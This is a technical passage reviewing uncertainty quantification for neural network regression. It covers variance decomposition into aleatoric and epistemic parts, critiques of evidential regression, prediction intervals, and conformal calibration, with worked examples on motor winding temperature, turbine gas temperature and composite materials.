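In *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) for Modeling Aleatoric Uncertainty in Scientific Machine Learning*, Pourkamali-Anaraki, Husseini and Stapleton (2024) tested networks on data whose noise varied with the input. Their first data set followed a cubic curve between −1 and 1, with noise three times as large at the right end as at the left. They drew ten outcomes at each of 100 inputs for training and at each of 50 inputs for testing, and tried sixteen network sizes. They measured how far each network's predicted distributions were from the observed ones by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The worst network, with three layers of two units, had a divergence of 0.447, nearly three times that of the best, which had four layers of six units.

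The best network explained 97% of the variation in the mean. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical alternative that usually assumes constant noise, did slightly better on the mean, but its interval widths had no useful correlation with the observed spread. The network's interval widths correlated strongly with the spread but were slightly too large. Part of that excess may come from how Pourkamali-Anaraki and colleagues measured the spread. They used the range of ten outcomes, which averages 3.08 standard deviations for normal noise, while a 90% interval of the kind they plot is 3.29 standard deviations wide. The intervals of a network that predicted the noise perfectly would therefore look about 7% too wide.

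The network was then tested on simulations of fibre-reinforced composites, where a random starting arrangement makes the results vary. It again explained about 97% of the variation in the mean, and its interval widths had a correlation of nearly 0.80 with the observed ones. This correlation is only limited reassurance for failure work, because it shows that the network can rank conditions from quiet to noisy but not that the widths are correct. Intervals that were all twice as wide as they should be would have the same correlation.

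Yi and Bessa's tests of VeBNN directly compare the predicted size of the noise with its true size. In the main test, they simulated a composite with randomly placed particles under changing deformation. The same deformation gives different stresses for different placements, so they measured the true scatter by repeating the simulation with at least 50 placements. The training sets had 50 to 1,000 deformation paths of 100 steps each. Their score, a Wasserstein distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in the mean and in the noise's standard deviation. A lower score is better, but a more accurate mean can lower it even if the noise estimate doesn't improve.

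Three losses were tried for the variance network, with the other two steps unchanged. The third, natural reparameterisation, rewrites the Gaussian loss in terms of m/v and −1/(2v), where m is the mean and v is the variance.

| Variance loss | Error of the mean, 50 paths | Combined score, 50 paths | Error of the mean, 1,000 paths | Combined score, 1,000 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-NLL (β = 0.5) | 24.7% | 0.0426 | 5.8% | 0.0104 |
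| Natural reparameterisation | 16.3% | 0.0361 | 6.1% | 0.0099 |
| Gamma | 15.1% | 0.0210 | 4.8% | 0.0067 |

At 50 paths, the gamma loss had half the combined score of beta-NLL, but its mean was also much better, so the noise estimate can't account for all of the improvement. Against natural reparameterisation, the score falls by 42% while the errors of the mean differ by only 7%, so most of that improvement probably comes from the noise estimate. Even the gamma loss needed a lot of data. Yi and Bessa's figures for the noise estimate fall from 0.0094 at 400 paths to 0.0067 at 1,000, although they describe the estimate as stable beyond 400.

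They also used photographs of faces. About 38 people had guessed the age of the person in each photograph, and the spread of their guesses is the noise. VeBNN scored 13.5, against 18.6 for a two-output network trained with beta-NLL. But the predicted mean had a typical error of about 18 years for both methods, so this test gives little evidence of how well either would recover the noise around an accurate mean.

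The simpler method remains competitive for an engineer who only needs to estimate the noise. On the composite, a single two-output network with β = 0.5, the best of the five values that Yi and Bessa tried, came close to VeBNN's combined score. With 1,000 paths, trying all five values took about 410 seconds on one graphics card, while two rounds of VeBNN took 378. Unlike the single network, VeBNN also estimates the model error. *Single- to multi-fidelity history-dependent learning with uncertainty quantification and disentanglement* (2025) applies the three steps to other models of how materials deform.

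## Separating the two parts, and how well the separation works

VeBNN estimates model error from the disagreement among many plausible networks, as most other methods do. A single network gives one mean and one variance for a duty state, but no estimate of how far off either might be. If several networks fit the training data about equally well but predict different means, most of them must be wrong, and the size of their disagreement suggests how large their errors are.

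### The law of total variance

Suppose that an engineer has a set of trained networks and picks one at random for each prediction. The chosen network predicts a mean m and a variance v, and the outcome y scatters around m with that variance. The expected value of y² under one network is v + m². Averaging this over the networks and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

Var(y) = E[v + m²] − (E[m])² = E[v] + Var(m)

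The total variance is therefore the average of the predicted variances plus the variance of the predicted means. The average variance serves as the aleatoric part, because it is the scatter that remains once a network has been chosen. The variance of the means serves as the epistemic part.

Five networks might give these invented predictions for the winding's middle duty state:

| Network | Predicted mean | Predicted noise variance |
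|---|---|---|
| A | 138 °C | 25 °C² |
| B | 141 °C | 22 °C² |
| C | 140 °C | 28 °C² |
| D | 143 °C | 24 °C² |
| E | 138 °C | 26 °C² |

The predicted variances average 25. The predicted means average 140, and their squared deviations from that average are 4, 1, 0, 9 and 4, which average 3.6. The total variance is therefore 28.6, which gives a standard deviation of 5.3 °C. The epistemic part, 3.6, is about an eighth of the total variance.

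Five networks give only a rough estimate of the spread in their predicted means. If the means follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for its variance runs from 1.6 to 37 °C², which corresponds to a standard deviation between 1.3 and 6.1 °C. More networks would narrow that range but require more training.

The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any set of networks, good or bad. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, derive it for wind power forecasts and point out that different ways of choosing the networks can give different splits, each valid for its own set. How the networks were chosen determines whether the two parts match the real noise and the real model error.

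### Three ways to get a set of networks

A deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, consists of networks with the same design and training data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they process the data. An ensemble typically has five or ten networks.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout switches off a random share of the hidden units at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off for predictions. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani suggested leaving it on and repeating the prediction, say 50 times, so that each pass uses a different random subset of the units. The spread of the predictions depends on the share of units switched off, which the engineer chooses, and with a share of zero all 50 predictions would be identical.

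A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the data under each set of weights, which gives the posterior, and the set of networks is a sample from it. The exact posterior is out of reach for all but tiny networks. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from it by simulating motion through the space of weights, and the Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution around the best-fitting weights. Variational inference picks a simple distribution q, usually an independent normal distribution for each weight, and adjusts it to minimise

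KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[ln p(data | weights)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between q and the prior. The expression is low when weights drawn from q explain the data well and q is close to the prior.

### Evidential regression

Deep evidential regression, which Amini and colleagues proposed in 2020, claims to give both parts from one network in a single pass. Instead of a mean and a variance, the network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which describe a probability distribution over possible means and variances. The predicted mean is γ, and the two parts are

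aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

The number ν acts like a count of imaginary measurements. If ν is 5, the epistemic variance is a fifth of the noise variance, as it would be for the average of five readings.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) showed that the data can't determine all four numbers. Under this model an outcome follows a Student's t-distribution with centre γ, 2α degrees of freedom and a squared width of β(1 + ν)/(να). β and ν affect the fit only through that width, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. For example, when α = 3, ν = 5 and β = 50 give an aleatoric variance of 25 and an epistemic variance of 5, while ν = 1 and β = 30 give 15 for both. In both cases the squared width is 20 and the total variance is 30, so no measurement could distinguish the two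 splits.

The training loss also contains a penalty proportional to |y − γ|(2ν + α), meant to lower the imaginary count where the predictions are bad. Training can always reduce this penalty by making ν smaller and adjusting β to keep the width fixed. In the example, this would lower the aleatoric part to zero and raise the epistemic part to 30, regardless of the data.

Training stops well before that point, which is why the method often gives sensible-looking results. Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from a cubic curve with a noise standard deviation of 3. The epistemic estimate rose outside the range of the training data, as it should. But the aleatoric estimate formed a hump that peaked at about 0.7, when it should have been 3 everywhere. They traced the epistemic result to the speed of learning. Large errors early in training push ν down quickly, so it ends up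 low wherever the network was slow to fit the curve. They therefore call the method a heuristic whose epistemic values are meaningful only relative to each other. The width of the t-distribution was close to 3, and they recommend it as the noise estimate instead. Their result is consistent with the poor performance of evidential regression in the tests by Nevin and colleagues.

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) make a related case about classifiers, which predict a category instead of a number. They proved that several popular evidential losses have the same ideal solution, and that this solution doesn't depend on the number of training examples, so a million examples would leave the same epistemic uncertainty as a thousand. The network ends up with the confidence it would have after a fixed number of observations,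 which is determined by a setting in the loss. Shen and colleagues conclude that these methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Parts of their analysis extend to some evidential methods for regression, but the objection to the four-output network rests on Meinert and colleagues' argument.

### What a good separation must do

A working split should pass two tests. If the engineer adds training data, the epistemic part should shrink and the aleatoric part should stay put. If the engineer adds noise to the outcomes, the aleatoric part should grow and the epistemic part should hardly move. (It may move a little, because noisier data say less about the mean.)

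In an early large benchmark presented at NeurIPS 2024, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared nineteen methods and measured the rank correlation between each method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates across images. The correlation was at least 0.78 for nearly all of the methods, and many readers took this as proof that the separation had failed.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reject that inference. If the true uncertainties are correlated, correct estimates have to be correlated too. The winding is a case of this, since its hottest state has both the most noise and the fewest recorded hours. A high correlation is also what one would see if both outputs were simply the total uncertainty under two names, so the correlation can't settle the matter in either direction.

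They ran the two tests directly. In one experiment they trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the data, and in the other they scrambled between 0% and 100% of the labels. The data were two sets of small images, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings. Their score, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error, uses the loss of accuracy in each experiment as a stand-in for the true change in uncertainty. It averages four quantities:

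- how far the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the loss of accuracy from scrambled labels falls short of 1
- how far the correlation between the epistemic estimate and the loss of accuracy from missing data falls short of 1
- the size of the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the loss from missing data, which should be 0
- the size of the correlation between the epistemic estimate and the loss from scrambled labels, which should also be 0

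Perfect separation scores 0. If a method reported the total uncertainty for both parts, all its correlations would be 1 and it would score 0.5, so 0.5 is a useful reference point for no separation.

They tried two formulas for the split. One uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the categories. It takes the average entropy of the individual networks as the aleatoric part, and the entropy of their averaged prediction minus that amount as the epistemic part. The other applies the variance split from regression to the raw scores that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities. The average errors over the four data sets were:

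| Source of the networks | Entropy split | Variance split on raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Flipout (a form of variational inference) | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.434 | 0.590 |
| DropConnect (drops weights instead of units) | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |

Even the best of these is closer to no separation than to perfect separation. With both formulas, the aleatoric part tracked added label noise well, and with the entropy split, the epistemic part also tracked missing data. The errors came mostly from leakage between the two parts. On one image set, for instance, the aleatoric estimate rose as the training set grew, although the images were no noisier.

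A deep ensemble did better on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with a total of 0.248. Scrambling the labels barely affected its epistemic estimate (correlation 0.015), but its aleatoric estimate was still strongly correlated with the loss of accuracy from missing data (0.947 in absolute value). Pretraining on another task made the score worse. An ensemble trained on ImageNet and then adapted to smaller images scored 0.545, compared with 0.332 for one trained from scratch.

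These scores capture the direction of a change better than its size. An aleatoric estimate that drifted by 1% in perfect step with the amount of data would get the same penalty as one that doubled. De Jong and colleagues also compare averages over whole data sets, so their experiments don't show whether the split is right for a particular image.

### From classification to regression

The numbers in the table don't transfer to a network that predicts temperature. Entropy over a fixed list of categories has a maximum, so a prediction whose aleatoric part reaches it has no room for an epistemic part, whereas variance has no maximum. The variance split on raw scores begins like the regression formula but then converts its output into probabilities and entropies, and this conversion may explain its poor results.

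The two tests and the warning about correlations do transfer. The warning applies to HybridFlow, a regression method that Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025) introduced to keep the two parts from interfering with each other during training. One model, a normalising flow, learns the distribution of the outcomes by passing a normally distributed variable through a chain of reversible functions, so it can represent skewed or many-peaked noise. The variance of 100 samples from the flow is the aleatoric part. A separate network then predicts the outcome from the inputs and a quantity computed by the flow, and Monte Carlo dropout in that network gives the epistemic part.

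On three small data sets, they measured the rank correlation between the two parts and compared it with two-output networks trained on the Gaussian likelihood and on beta-NLL:

| Data set | HybridFlow | Gaussian likelihood | Beta-NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 0.149 | −0.334 | 0.240 |
| Boston house prices | 0.333 | 0.456 | 0.562 |
| Concrete strength | 0.147 | 0.265 | 0.163 |

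HybridFlow has the weakest correlation each time, but that is little evidence of separation, because two columns of unrelated random numbers would be even less correlated. The flow can also misfit the data, and the method does not estimate that error. Van Katwyk and Bergen call separation inherently difficult and say that nobody has a definitive solution. Their stronger result is on accuracy. Among the methods that estimate uncertainty, HybridFlow had the smallest or joint smallest prediction error on nine of twelve standard regression data sets.

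### What disagreement leaves out

All of these tests assume that disagreement among networks is a fair measure of model error. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, first posted in 2025, argue that it can't be. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Epistemic uncertainty should cover every way in which the predicted distribution can differ from the true one.
2. The expected squared error of a prediction is the noise variance, plus the squared bias, plus the variance of the prediction. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions over all possible training sets and random starts.
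3. The epistemic part of the split is a variance among networks, so it contains no bias.
4. The aleatoric part absorbs the bias, because a learned variance settles at the noise plus the squared error of the mean.
5. The variance of the prediction has two sources, the choice of training data and the randomness of training, and common methods capture only some of it.

Bias therefore makes the aleatoric part too large and is left out of the epistemic part, which is too small even without bias.

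The winding shows how this could happen. Suppose that its temperature curve bends sharply upwards at heavy load and that the training penalises sharp bends. Five networks might then predict between 145.5 and 146.5 °C for a state whose true mean is 150 °C. Their predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.3 °C, although all of them are about 4 °C too low. The learned noise rises from the true 8 °C to √(8² + 4²), or 8.9 °C, because it includes this error. An engineer who trusted the split would conclude that more data on heavy loads would hardly help.

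Jiménez and colleagues argue that even a network large enough to represent any curve does not avoid bias, because finite data always call for some regularisation, such as penalties on large weights or stopping the training early. Regularisation pulls the networks towards similar smooth functions, so it can reduce their disagreement while increasing their shared error.

The missing variance is easiest to see without a neural network. Five computers that each average the same 100 hours in the middle state will agree exactly, but their answer is still typically off by half a degree. Similarly, all members of a deep ensemble learn from the same data, so they disagree only because training a neural network is partly random.

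Jiménez and colleagues tested this on an artificial curve that oscillates quickly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. They drew 20 training sets and trained 10 networks on each to measure how much the predictions actually varied. With 100 training points, the variance was 0.041, while a ten-member deep ensemble gave an epistemic variance of 0.007. The ensemble's average deviation from the true curve was 0.147. Its square, which is comparable to a variance, is about 0.022, three times the ensemble's epistemic variance. On the left of the curve, the networks' noise estimates included their own error in fitting the curve.

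The missing variation between training sets probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.007 and 0.041, since Jiménez and colleagues found that the random start mattered more than the choice of data at almost every point. Differences in training time may have contributed. Bootstrapping, which gives each member its own random sample of the data to supply the missing variation, did not improve the estimate, which was 0.006.

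Jiménez and colleagues advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds, but their own results show that this isn't safe for every method. With the same 100 points, variational inference gave 0.079, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo 2.1 and the Laplace approximation 4.2, all above the measured variance and the last two by a factor of 50 or more. They attribute the high values to a failure to learn the curve. They may be right, but an engineer with only a Laplace estimate could not tell that it was a hundred times too high.

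The claim that bias is always left out also has an exception, which is when the prior is correct. Suppose that the mean temperature varies from motor to motor around a known design value with a standard deviation of 5 °C, and that an engineer has one measurement with 5 °C of noise. The Bayesian estimate lies halfway between the design value and the measurement. Across many motors, the squared bias from this pull towards the design value averages 6.25 °C², and the variance of the estimate is also 6.25 °C². The posterior variance is their sum, 12.5 °C², so the epistemic part includes both bias and variance on average. But nobody knows the correct prior for thousands of network weights, and Jiménez and colleagues are right that the choice becomes rather arbitrary there, so their argument holds for neural networks in practice.

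### A transformer and a wind turbine

Two engineering studies show how much the split can depend on choices made in training. Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, estimated the oil temperature inside a transformer at a floating solar plant in Spain, because heat ages the insulation. They used physics-informed networks, whose loss includes a penalty for violating a physical law, here the heat diffusion equation, at a chosen number of points in space and time. They compared a Bayesian version, trained by variational inference, with one that used Monte Carlo dropout.

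| | Bayesian network | Dropout network |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic part | 0.001 to 0.016 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.10 to 1.4 | 0.5 to 5.5 |
| Typical temperature error | 1.09 | 1.90 |
| Largest estimate of accumulated ageing | 8.83 minutes | 8.65 minutes |
| Largest standard deviation of that ageing | 1.48 minutes | 13.09 minutes |

The two networks give nearly the same estimates of ageing, but their uncertainties differ by a factor of nine. The Bayesian network was more accurate and looks better calibrated overall, but its epistemic part is suspiciously small. If the largest epistemic value, 0.016, is a variance, as the paper's formulas imply, the corresponding standard deviation is about 0.13, an eighth of the typical error. Unless measurement noise accounts for nearly all of that error, much of the model error must have ended up in the aleatoric part, as Jiménez and colleagues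 would predict.

Ramirez and colleagues also applied one of the two tests, adding noise of 2%, 4% and 6% to the measurements of temperature and load. The aleatoric part grew at each step and the epistemic part stayed about the same, as they should. In a second experiment, they raised the number of points at which training checks the heat equation from 10,000 to 20,000. The epistemic part shrank, but the aleatoric part grew. The transformer and its sensors were unchanged, so the increase in the aleatoric part can only have come from the training.

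Chen and colleagues separated the two parts of the uncertainty in predictions of a wind turbine's power from the wind and the turbine's recent output. They trained the networks with beta-NLL at several values of β. Raising β made the predictions more accurate and lowered the epistemic part for all three methods they tried. The aleatoric part changed its distribution over wind speeds, without a matching decrease. In a simpler test on an artificial curve with growing noise, β = 1 made the aleatoric part almost constant, so the networks no longer showed where the noise was large.

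The method used to produce the networks had a clearer effect on whether the scatter was classed as aleatoric or epistemic. Above about 11 metres per second, the turbine's data are sparse and its output varies more. Deep ensembles and DropConnect gave high aleatoric uncertainty there. Variational inference did not, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it classed this variability as epistemic. An engineer using the ensemble might accept the scatter as a property of the turbine, while one using variational inference might collect more data in strong winds.

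Chen and colleagues also tested the networks on the artificial curve at inputs between 10 and 15, where the true noise keeps growing, after training them on inputs between 0 and 10. The epistemic part rose for every method, as it should for unfamiliar inputs. The aleatoric part stayed flat for the ensemble and for variational inference, so a noise estimate can be too low when a machine runs harder than it did in the training data.

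Finally, Chen and colleagues trained networks on between 10% and 100% of three years of hourly wind power records from Great Britain. The epistemic part fell as the data grew. The aleatoric part also fell, until the networks were trained on about 30% of the data for deep ensembles and 50% for variational inference, and then levelled off. They attribute the fall in the aleatoric part to networks that had too little data to fit the curve well, so the error from the poor fit was included in the noise estimate.

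That experiment is easy to repeat with a motor's records. An engineer can retrain the network on half of them and compare its noise estimate with the one from the full set. If the full-set estimate is clearly lower, part of the half-set estimate was model error, and part of the full-set estimate may be too. Similar estimates are weaker evidence that model error is absent, because a bias that more data doesn't remove, like the missed bend at heavy load, would also leave the estimate unchanged.

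## From estimated noise to prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the next outcome with a stated probability. If the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean m(x) and standard deviation s(x), the 95% interval is

m(x) ± 1.96 s(x)

because a standard normal variable lies between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95% of cases. An upper prediction bound allows misses only at the top, so it needs a smaller multiple, m(x) + 1.645 s(x). For the winding's middle duty state, with a mean of 140 °C and noise of 5 °C, the interval runs from 130.2 to 149.8 °C and the upper bound is 148.2 °C.

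### Noise alone or noise plus model error

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and it depends on what s(x) includes. Suppose the network's mean is typically off by 3 °C in either direction. New outcomes then scatter around the predictions by 5.8 °C instead of 5 °C. An interval built from the noise alone extends 9.8 °C each way and covers 90.7% of them instead of 95%. Including the model error widens the interval to 11.4 °C each way and restores 95% coverage. An error in one direction has a larger effect on an upper bound. If the network predicts 137 °C for the middle state, the noise-only bound is 145.2 °C, and the winding exceeds it in 15% of hours instead of 5%.

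Wu and Politis (2025), in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, found in simulations that the formula's intervals cover too few outcomes even when the noise is normal and the sample is large, because the formula leaves out the error in the estimates. They instead use a separate network for each temperature on a grid to estimate the probability that the outcome is at or below that temperature. They correct these probabilities so that they never fall as the temperature rises, then form the interval from two grid points whose probabilities differ by at least 95 percentage points. They prove that the interval's coverage approaches the stated level as the amount of data grows.

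Adding the disagreement among several networks to the learned noise is a simpler way to get prediction intervals. But the learned noise may already include some model error, or overfitting may have made it too small. An engineer can't know beforehand which error is larger, so they need to check the intervals on data that the networks have not seen.

Leaving out the noise is a worse mistake. In *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) describe a "naive" ensemble interval whose standard deviation comes only from the spread of the networks' predictions. The five networks in the previous section had a spread of 1.9 °C around 140 °C. Their naive 95% interval would run from 136.3 to 143.7 °C, and the winding temperature would fall inside it in only 54% of hours.

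### Prediction, confidence and tolerance intervals

The naive interval resembles a confidence interval, which is a range for the true mean. A tolerance interval is a range that should contain at least a stated share of all future outcomes. The three differ clearly for 100 recorded hours with an average of 140 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C:

| Interval | What it should contain | Range |
|---|---|---|
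| 95% confidence interval | The true mean | 139.0 to 141.0 °C |
| 95% prediction interval | The next hour's peak | 130.0 to 150.0 °C |
| 95% tolerance interval for 95% of outcomes | At least 95% of all future peaks | 128.8 to 151.2 °C |

With more data, the confidence interval shrinks towards a single point, while the prediction and tolerance intervals approach 130.2 to 149.8 °C. The prediction interval's 95% is an average over all the samples of 100 hours that the engineer might have collected. Nearly half of those samples give an interval that contains less than 95% of future peaks, and the rest give one that contains more. The tolerance interval is wider, so that only 5% of samples give an interval that contains less than 95% of future peaks.

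Barry-Straume, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification Methodologies for Predicting Turbine Gas Temperature Degradation*, recommend prediction intervals for temperature, because an operator wants to know about the next reading. For an engine's remaining life they prefer confidence intervals, because long-term plans depend on average wear. Confidence intervals suit a budget for a whole fleet, but a single engine can wear out well before the average, so the owner of one engine needs a prediction interval for its life too.

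### Measuring coverage and width

Dewolf and colleagues call a method valid if its coverage is at least the stated level. They also point out that an interval containing every possible value is valid and useless, so engineers report the width as well. Normalised width is the average width divided by the range of the observed outcomes. The coverage-width criterion combines the two measures. With W for the average width, C for the coverage and P for its target, the criterion equals W if C is at least P, and otherwise

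W × (1 + exp(−η(C − P)))

Lower values are better, and η sets the penalty for poor coverage. The scores that Barry-Straume and colleagues publish imply an η of about 50. With that setting, a drop in coverage from 95.0% to 94.9% more than doubles a method's score, and coverage of 35% multiplies the width by about 11 trillion.

The Winkler score has no such jump, because its penalty grows in proportion to the size of the miss. For a 95% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The average score is lowest when the ends of the interval are the true 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) uses the score to rank methods.

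Averages of either kind can hide a failure in one duty state. Suppose the network predicts the winding's mean correctly but its intervals are ±9.9 °C in every state. The intervals cover 95% of hours in the two cooler states, where the noise is 5 °C, but only 78% in the 150 °C state, where the noise is 8 °C. The overall coverage is still 95% because the 150 °C state accounts for only 1% of the hours.

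The overall figure is called marginal coverage, and the figure for a given duty state is called conditional coverage. Failure analysis requires conditional coverage, because nearly all of the winding's failures occur in the state with 78% coverage. Lawal and colleagues note that no method can guarantee conditional coverage at every input from a finite sample. They instead sort the test data into groups, such as bands of speed or age, and report the lowest coverage among them. This is a better warning than the average, but they accept groups of as few as 15 points, where a single outcome changes the coverage by almost 7 percentage points. The lowest of several such noisy figures also tends to be below the true lowest coverage.

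### Conformal calibration

Split conformal calibration corrects the width of the intervals using errors on held-out data. It has four steps:

1. Train the network on part of the data and keep n other hours for calibration.
2. For each calibration hour, divide the size of the error by the learned standard deviation. This gives a score, |y − m(x)| / s(x).
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted share of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
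4. For a new duty state, use the interval m(x) ± q s(x).

With 99 calibration hours and α = 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest score is 2.3 instead of the expected 1.96, the learned noise was too small for the network's errors, and an interval with s = 5 °C widens from ±9.8 to ±11.5 °C. For an upper bound, the engineer keeps the sign of the error, so only outcomes above the prediction produce high scores.

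The method works because the new hour's score, when added to the n calibration scores, is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. This holds if the hours are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The probability that the new score is among the k smallest is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α for the k from step 3. At α = 5%, k exceeds n if there are fewer than 19 calibration hours, and the interval must then be infinite. The small error rates that failure work requires need many more calibration hours.

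The argument doesn't require normal noise or an accurate network. If the learned standard deviation is half the correct value everywhere, all scores double, so q doubles and the intervals are the same as with the correct values. But calibration can't correct wrong ratios between the standard deviations for different duty states. If the network outputs a standard deviation of 5 °C for all three states of the winding, the intervals again have constant width, with 78% coverage in the hottest state.

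The guarantee holds on average over duty states, weighted by how often each occurs in the calibration data. It is also an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With 99 hours of data, the true coverage after calibrating on one particular set typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points. Calibrating each duty state separately would give each its own guarantee, but the hottest state would need at least 19 hours of its own data, which would take about 1,900 hours of ordinary logging to collect.

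Exchangeability can fail even when the conditions of use don't change. Lawal and colleagues showed this on NASA's simulated turbofan engine records, in which each engine contributes many rows. They compared calibration on whole engines that the model had not seen with calibration on random rows, some from engines in the training data. Random rows produced intervals 10–30% narrower, because a model makes smaller errors on an engine when it has seen other rows from it. On new engines, constant-width conformal intervals had 90% coverage after calibration on rows and 96% after calibration on engines. In the worst band of remaining life, coverage was 78% instead of 90%. Consecutive hours of a winding's operation share the same dirt and much of the same heat, so calibrating on hours scattered among the training data would cause the same problem.

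### Turbine gas temperature

The comparison by Barry-Straume and colleagues, from Virginia Tech and Rolls-Royce, used confidential records of real jet engines. Networks predicted the gas temperature at the inlet of the low-pressure turbine from three shaft speeds and two compressor pressures. The records covered take-off, climb and cruise. There were 122 engines for training and tuning and six for testing, and the target coverage was 95%. None of the five methods used conformal calibration:

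- Dropout makes 50 passes for each prediction.
- The ensemble has ten networks. Barry-Straume and colleagues call it a bootstrap, although it does not resample the data.
- The constant-width method assumes normal errors with one standard deviation, estimated from held-out data.
- In the learned-bounds method, a network outputs both ends of the interval. Its loss is the average width plus a penalty for each degree by which an outcome falls outside.
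- The two-output network gets its estimate of model error from a small ensemble.

| Method | Overall coverage | Average width | Coverage at take-off | Coverage in climb | Coverage in cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 96% | 70.6 °C | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Ensemble | 35% | 6.8 °C | 26% | 35% | 56% |
| Constant width | 94% | 32.2 °C | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Learned bounds | 98% | 39.7 °C | 100% | 99% | 100% |
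| Two-output network | 96% | 37.1 °C | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Dropout looks well calibrated overall, with 96% coverage, but its intervals miss almost half of the take-off readings because they are narrowest there. An operator who saw only the overall coverage would not notice this failure.

But the overall figures don't fit the phase figures, and Barry-Straume and colleagues don't explain why. The constant-width method covers 94% overall but more than 99% in every phase, and dropout's overall width of 70.6 °C is larger than its width in any phase. An average can't lie outside the range of its parts, so the overall and phase results must come from different models or different data. Only comparisons within a column are therefore safe.

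The ensemble's intervals are too narrow to include much noise. A width of 6.8 °C implies a standard deviation of 1.7 °C, but the reported errors have a typical size of 7.4 °C. The description of the method includes a noise term estimated from held-out errors, which should have made the intervals about four times wider. A later passage calls dropout and the ensemble "epistemic-only", which fits the numbers better. If so, the 35% is the coverage of the naive interval that Dewolf and colleagues describe and isn't evidence against ensembles that include noise.

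The learned bounds have high coverage because of their loss. Like the pinball loss, it is lowest when a fixed share of outcomes falls beyond each bound. That share is one divided by the penalty, so the starting penalty of 75 corresponds to 1.3% of outcomes beyond each bound and 97.3% coverage, close to the measured 98%. With a penalty of 40, the target coverage would be 95% and the loss would be the Winkler score.

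Barry-Straume and colleagues prefer the two-output network because it has the best score on the coverage-width criterion. The constant-width method gave narrower intervals and scored worse only because its coverage was about one point below the target. With six test engines, that shortfall could easily be due to chance.

### Electric-motor temperature

In a master's thesis at Paderborn University, *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven motor drive temperature estimation models*, Gupta (2026) studied a case close to the winding example. The data are 185 hours of test-bench recordings, divided into 69 driving profiles, from a 52-kilowatt motor of the kind used in electric cars. The targets are the temperatures of the rotor's permanent magnet and three stationary parts, including the winding. The base model is a thermal neural network, in which small networks estimate the heat losses and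 conductances in a set of heat-flow equations.

Gupta added five methods to it: dropout, a ten-member deep ensemble, evidential regression trained on likelihood, evidential regression trained on the continuous ranked probability score, and a Gaussian process that predicted the thermal network's remaining error. A Gaussian process assumes that similar inputs have similar outcomes, and its kernel function sets how quickly that similarity fades with distance. Gupta then multiplied each method's variances by a constant, chosen for each target on a single calibration profile, and tested the result on three other profiles.

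The measure of calibration was the miscalibration area, which is the area between the curves of stated and observed coverage across all levels from 0 to 100%. It is 0 for perfect calibration and at most 0.5.

| Method | Miscalibration, winding | Miscalibration, magnet | Typical error, magnet | Estimated noise, magnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.15 | 0.29 | 1.95 °C | 0.09 °C |
| Dropout | 0.07 | 0.18 | 1.71 °C | 0.18 °C |
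| Evidential, likelihood | 0.02 | 0.26 | 2.18 °C | 0.75 °C |
| Evidential, ranked probability | 0.15 | 0.13 | 2.09 °C | 0.53 °C |
| Gaussian process | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.03 °C | 1.62 °C |

The Gaussian process had the best calibration on average over the four temperatures. Part of its advantage may come from its training data, which included four profiles that Gupta had kept out of the thermal network's training. The Gaussian process was therefore trained partly on errors the network made on unfamiliar data.

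The ensemble's calibration transferred badly for the magnet. After rescaling, its average predicted standard deviation was 0.47 °C, about a quarter of the typical error. Gupta acknowledges that one calibration profile might not capture all operating conditions, but concludes from the low miscalibration areas that this was not a limiting factor. The magnet column suggests otherwise, since four of the five methods have an area of at least 0.13 there, on the same motor and test bench.

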